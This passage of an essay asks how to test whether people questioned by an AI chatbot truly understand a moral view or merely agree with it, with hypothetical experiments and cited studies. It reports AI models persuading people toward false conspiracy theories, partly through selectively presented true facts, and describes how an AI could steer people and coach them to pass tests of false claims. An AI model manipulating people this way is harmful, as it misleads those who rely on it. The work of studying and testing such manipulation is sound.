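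Several weeks later, the tester will learn more by asking him for the reason again and trying another case than by checking whether he holds the same view. A view that lasts that long didn't depend on the mood of the conversation or on a wish to please the chatbot, but slogans and habits last too, and chatbots have shifted people's moral views for at least two weeks. It doesn't matter if he has forgotten the chatbot's phrases, as long as he can still work out what to do about the bicycle.

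The opposing questioner is the most direct check on guided agreement. This questioner tries the excuses that the man's second friend offered, such as the ladder's age. If the man can say what is wrong with them, his view doesn't depend on the chatbot's choice of questions. A stubborn man would also hold firm, so the questioner should include a good objection, such as that the neighbour has already thrown the ladder away. If the man still insists on warning him about the rung, he isn't following the reason for the warning. Giving way doesn't prove that the man had merely agreed, because an expert questioner can leave a person who is right without an answer, as Adeimantus complained. The man should therefore have a day to think and a chance to go back over the steps.

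Even someone who passes all the tests may believe something false. Dishaw points out that nobody can understand why Brazil won the 1986 World Cup, because Argentina won it. Likewise, nobody can recognize the truth of a false moral claim, however well he explains and defends it. Passing can show only that a person now holds a view for reasons he can use.

### Leading people in both directions

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 200 people who are undecided about whether it is wrong to read a dead parent's private diary, and randomly split them into two groups of 100. An AI asks the first group questions that lead toward the view that reading the diary is wrong, and asks the second group questions that lead toward the view that it isn't. Afterwards, 70% of the first group agree that it is wrong, and 60% of the second group agree that it isn't.

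Nobody has to know the truth about diaries to see that something has gone badly. If reading the diary is wrong, the 60% in the second group have agreed to a falsehood. If it isn't wrong, the 70% in the first group have. So in one of the groups, at least 60% agreed to something false. (This assumes that the claim has the same truth value for everybody, which Street, for one, would deny.)

Everyone then takes the tests. Afterward, 45% of the first group and 10% of the second still hold the view the AI led them to. Among those who had agreed before the tests, about 64% of the first group and about 17% of the second kept their view.

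If people had nothing to go on except the AI's lead, and the AI led both groups equally well, the two views should have survived about equally often, because people were assigned to the groups at random. With 100 people in each group, a difference between 70% and 60% could be luck, but one between 45% and 10% almost certainly isn't, so something besides the lead must favour the first view. Perhaps there are better reasons for it, and people discovered them when they had to explain and defend what they had said, while most of the second group had little to say. Even then, the tests let some mistakes through, because one of the two views is false and at least 10% of the group led to it passed while believing it.

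A shared bias could produce the same numbers. Suppose nearly all the participants had parents who punished them for opening other people's letters. The thought of reading a dead person's diary makes them uneasy, and because of that unease they talk about privacy, judge new cases the same way, and hold their view for weeks, even when a questioner argues against it. All of this could happen whether or not the dead have any claim to privacy.

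Researchers could partly check for this by repeating the experiment with people whose parents taught them different things. If the gap disappears among people from families where everyone read everyone's letters, upbringing probably explains it. If the gap remains, both kinds of family would have to share any bias that explains it, which is less likely but possible.

The AI may have a bias of its own. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that on subjective questions, AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. An AI that leans toward privacy might therefore have led the first group with better questions. Using the same AI as the opposing questioner would increase the effect of this bias, because the first group would get a strong lead and a weak challenge, and the second group the reverse. The gap between 45% and 10% could then come entirely from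 the AI's leanings. Researchers could guard against this by using several AI systems with different leanings and having each one lead in both directions.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of arguing for and against a claim, although it studied conspiracy theories rather than moral claims. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, the model was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these two effects could easily be due to chance. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false,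 yet people thought the model made stronger arguments and was more collaborative when it argued for the theories.

The two effects responded differently to correction. One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o had argued for this, and 10% sure after a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims. In the first experiment, people believed the theories 5.8 points less after such corrections than they had at the start. In the fourth, which used newer models, corrections also undid the effect of arguing for a theory, but not the effect of arguing against one.

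The challenges weren't equal, although this looks like the result one would hope for from an opposing questioner. People whom the AI had led toward a conspiracy theory learned that it had deceived them. Correcting an AI's false claims *against* a theory is a much gentler challenge than arguing that the theory is true. A fair test would challenge both groups equally hard.

Three of the four newer models moved people in whichever direction the researchers requested. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Such a refusal is welcome when the theory is false, but in the diary experiment it would create a difference between the groups before anyone had taken a test, and that difference would reflect what the AI would agree to argue.

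### Calibrating the tests on known answers

Researchers can't look up whether it is wrong to read the diary, so they can't learn from that experiment how often the tests favour truths. They could find out by using questions with known answers and leading some people toward truths and others toward falsehoods. Suppose, again with invented figures, that when the AI leads people toward a truth, they agree 70% of the time and go on to pass the tests 45% of the time. When it leads them toward a falsehood, they agree 60% of the time and go on to pass 10% of the time.

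To measure how strongly each result supports the claim, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that the claim was true before the conversation by the rate for truths divided by the rate for falsehoods. If the odds start even, agreement multiplies them by 70/60, or about 1.17, making the claim 54% likely to be true. Passing the tests multiplies them by 45/10, or 4.5, making it 82% likely.

| What the person does | Rate for truths | Rate for falsehoods | Chance that the claim is true, from even odds |
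|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| Doesn't agree | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| Passes the tests | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| Doesn't pass | 55% | 90% | 38% |

Not passing is weaker evidence than passing, because more than half of the people whom the AI led to a truth don't pass either. When a second person passes, we can multiply the odds by 4.5 again only if the two people pass for independent reasons, which raises the chance from 82% to 95%. If they pass because they share an upbringing, the second pass adds very little.

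*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports real figures for agreement. People judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, and in some sessions a single AI adviser then argued against their first answer. They switched to the AI's answer 74.7% of the time when it was right and 50.7% of the time when it was wrong. By the same arithmetic, their agreement would raise a 50% chance that the AI was right to about 60%. The rates might differ for undecided people, since these participants had already chosen a side, but the invented 54% is evidently plausible.

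When two AI systems argued opposite sides in front of the same sort of judge, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser that was right about half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser made no significant difference. So besides testing a belief, an opposing questioner may help some people see a truth they would not see without facing the other side.

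Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related matter that the debate hadn't covered, which resembles the test of a new case. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as the benefit carrying over. But the rise wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people had learned something they could apply elsewhere.

There is some reason to expect similar rates in ethics. Explaining a claim, applying it and spotting a bad objection are fairly general skills, and someone who accepted a claim about vaccines without understanding it may well accept one about promises in the same way. But people who are wrong about a vaccine are often wrong for different reasons, and some will remember a fact that doesn't fit. Moral mistakes can come from an upbringing that a whole society shares. If that upbringing biases people towards the falsehood, the rates could even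 be reversed, with 10% passing for truths and 45% for falsehoods. A pass should then lower a 50% probability that the claim is true to 18%.

Researchers could calibrate the tests on moral questions with uncontroversial answers, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But hardly anyone is undecided about that, and an AI would find it very difficult to lead people to the wrong answer, so the tests would seem more reliable than they are on hard questions. Another option is to ask what follows from a principle. For example, there is a definite answer to whether "always do whatever does the most good" permits Nora to break her promise. These questions would test whether people can follow moral reasoning, but not whether they can tell a true principle from a false one.

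Where people's moral judgements are at least somewhat reliable, passing the tests seems to be better evidence than agreeing. How much better is unknown, and the 82% comes from factual questions, so it can't be assumed to hold for ethics.

### Whether an AI could lead people to pass

An AI has some advantages over Socrates as a questioner. Socrates had only one conversation with Callicles, whereas a chatbot can discuss a new case with someone every week without losing patience. It can ask the same question in many different ways, as Socrates thought the slave would need. It can also argue each side, and the results on debate suggest that hearing both sides helps, at least on factual questions.

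The AI chooses every question, and the person never sees the ones it left out. Requiring it to be truthful doesn't fully solve this. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, partly by presenting true facts selectively or without context. An AI that only asks questions could do the same by choosing which facts to ask about.

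An AI that can foresee a person's answers could also plan how to lead them to its conclusion, the way an expert plans moves in Adeimantus' comparison to draughts. Worse, it could prepare them for the tests by rehearsing the explanation with them, giving them practice cases, and warning them about likely objections. A good teacher does all of this too. But if the AI did it equally well for a false claim, passing the tests would show only that the person had learned what the AI taught.

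Testers can make this harder by keeping their cases secret from the AI and varying them. The person can also ask some of the questions, as Rahman and colleagues' judges could. Most importantly, researchers can have the same AI prepare people for the opposite view. If about as many pass, passing after a conversation with that AI is poor evidence of recognition, however impressive each person sounds. An AI could do well by this standard with people whose starting judgements are sound and badly with people whose aren't, so the result would apply only to the AI, group of people and kind of question tested.

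### A questioner who already holds the answer

Socrates knew how to double the square before he questioned the slave. A questioner who knows the answer can give it away without meaning to, even with a neutral question. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020), four- and five-year-olds guessed which of two cups hid a sticker. The experimenter then asked, in a neutral tone, "Is that your final guess?" When she had looked inside the cups, 14 of 22 children changed their guess, compared with 7 of 22 when she hadn't. In a second experiment, the counts were 12 of 18 and 6 of 18.

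The children had learned nothing new about the cups, but changing their guess was sensible. In recorded conversations at home, mothers responded with a neutral question to 8% of clearly right answers and 35% of clearly wrong ones. A child who knows this can treat the question as a hint that the answer was wrong. Earlier research cited by Bonawitz and colleagues found that adults change their answers less than four-year-olds do when someone repeats a question. But an adult who believes a chatbot knows a lot could make the same inference from "Are you sure?" That would give him a reason to change his mind about his promise, but the reason would be about the chatbot rather than the promise.

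A questioner can still know the answer. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that even telling someone the answer can give her understanding, if she already grasps most of the reason. In one example, a girl called Sarah knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her, but has never thought about her brother's pain. She hits him, and her mother tells her that this is just as wrong. Although her mother states the answer, Sarah understands it largely by connecting it to what she already grasps about why hitting her sister is wrong.

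The paper then claims that Sarah would lose this understanding if she stopped trusting her mother, which seems doubtful. Once she has noticed that her brother cries for the same reason her sister does, she no longer needs her mother's word for it. If she did, that would suggest she hadn't seen the point for herself.

This suggests a further test, in which the tester truthfully tells the man with the ladder, after the conversation, that the chatbot often gives bad moral advice. If he agreed because he trusted it, he should now be less sure. If he recognized why he has to mention the rung, the news gives him grounds to check his thinking, but he can do that by considering his neighbour on the ladder, and he will still see why he has to mention it. A questioner who already has the answer can therefore lead someone else to recognize it, as long as that person's belief doesn't continue to depend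 on the questioner.

### What is missing when people only agree with a truth

Suppose an AI is right about a moral question and people simply agree with it. They believe the truth, and the neighbour hears about his ladder, so it isn't obvious that anything is missing.

Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that something is missing when people accept a moral view only because someone told them it was true. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realizes that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge this way, but denies that it normally gives them understanding, which they have to develop through practice. Without understanding, Eleanor is badly placed to judge a similar question that her friend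 hasn't answered, and her actions lose some of their merit. In a related example, a shopkeeper gives customers the right change only because somebody told him that he should. He does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks this gives moral testimony an undeserved bad reputation. People rely on moral advice all the time. In one example, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl in her class, and she can't tell whether it has become bullying. She knows that loyalty may cloud her judgement, so she asks someone she trusts, which seems wise. Sliwa admits that other cases are disturbing, such as a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. But she argues that this disturbs us because he didn't already know the answer.

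Hills and Sliwa are closer than they first appear. Hills grants in her later survey that people with poor judgement may do better to follow advice, and says only that relying on testimony is typically less than ideal. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that accepting reliable testimony needn't reduce anyone's understanding, and can even protect it by removing doubts that would have led a person to drop a true belief. On this view, Susan can take the advice today, and her mistake would be to stop there without trying to work out what made the pranks cruel.

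Conversation may also be unable to supply some kinds of understanding. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticizes Hills's list of abilities for leaving out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has been the new girl in a class may recognize bullying sooner than a person who can explain it better. A test that rewards explanations would wrongly rank the better explainer higher, so some of the new cases should require noticing what is going on as well as reasoning about it.

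If the man with the ladder only agrees with the chatbot, his neighbour is as safe this time as if he had recognized the truth himself. But he will need to ask again about the bicycle, and he may not think to, because a frayed cable won't strike him as a moral question. His friend can still talk him out of mentioning the cracked rung. And if the chatbot one day tells him he needn't mention one, he will have no reason of his own to object.
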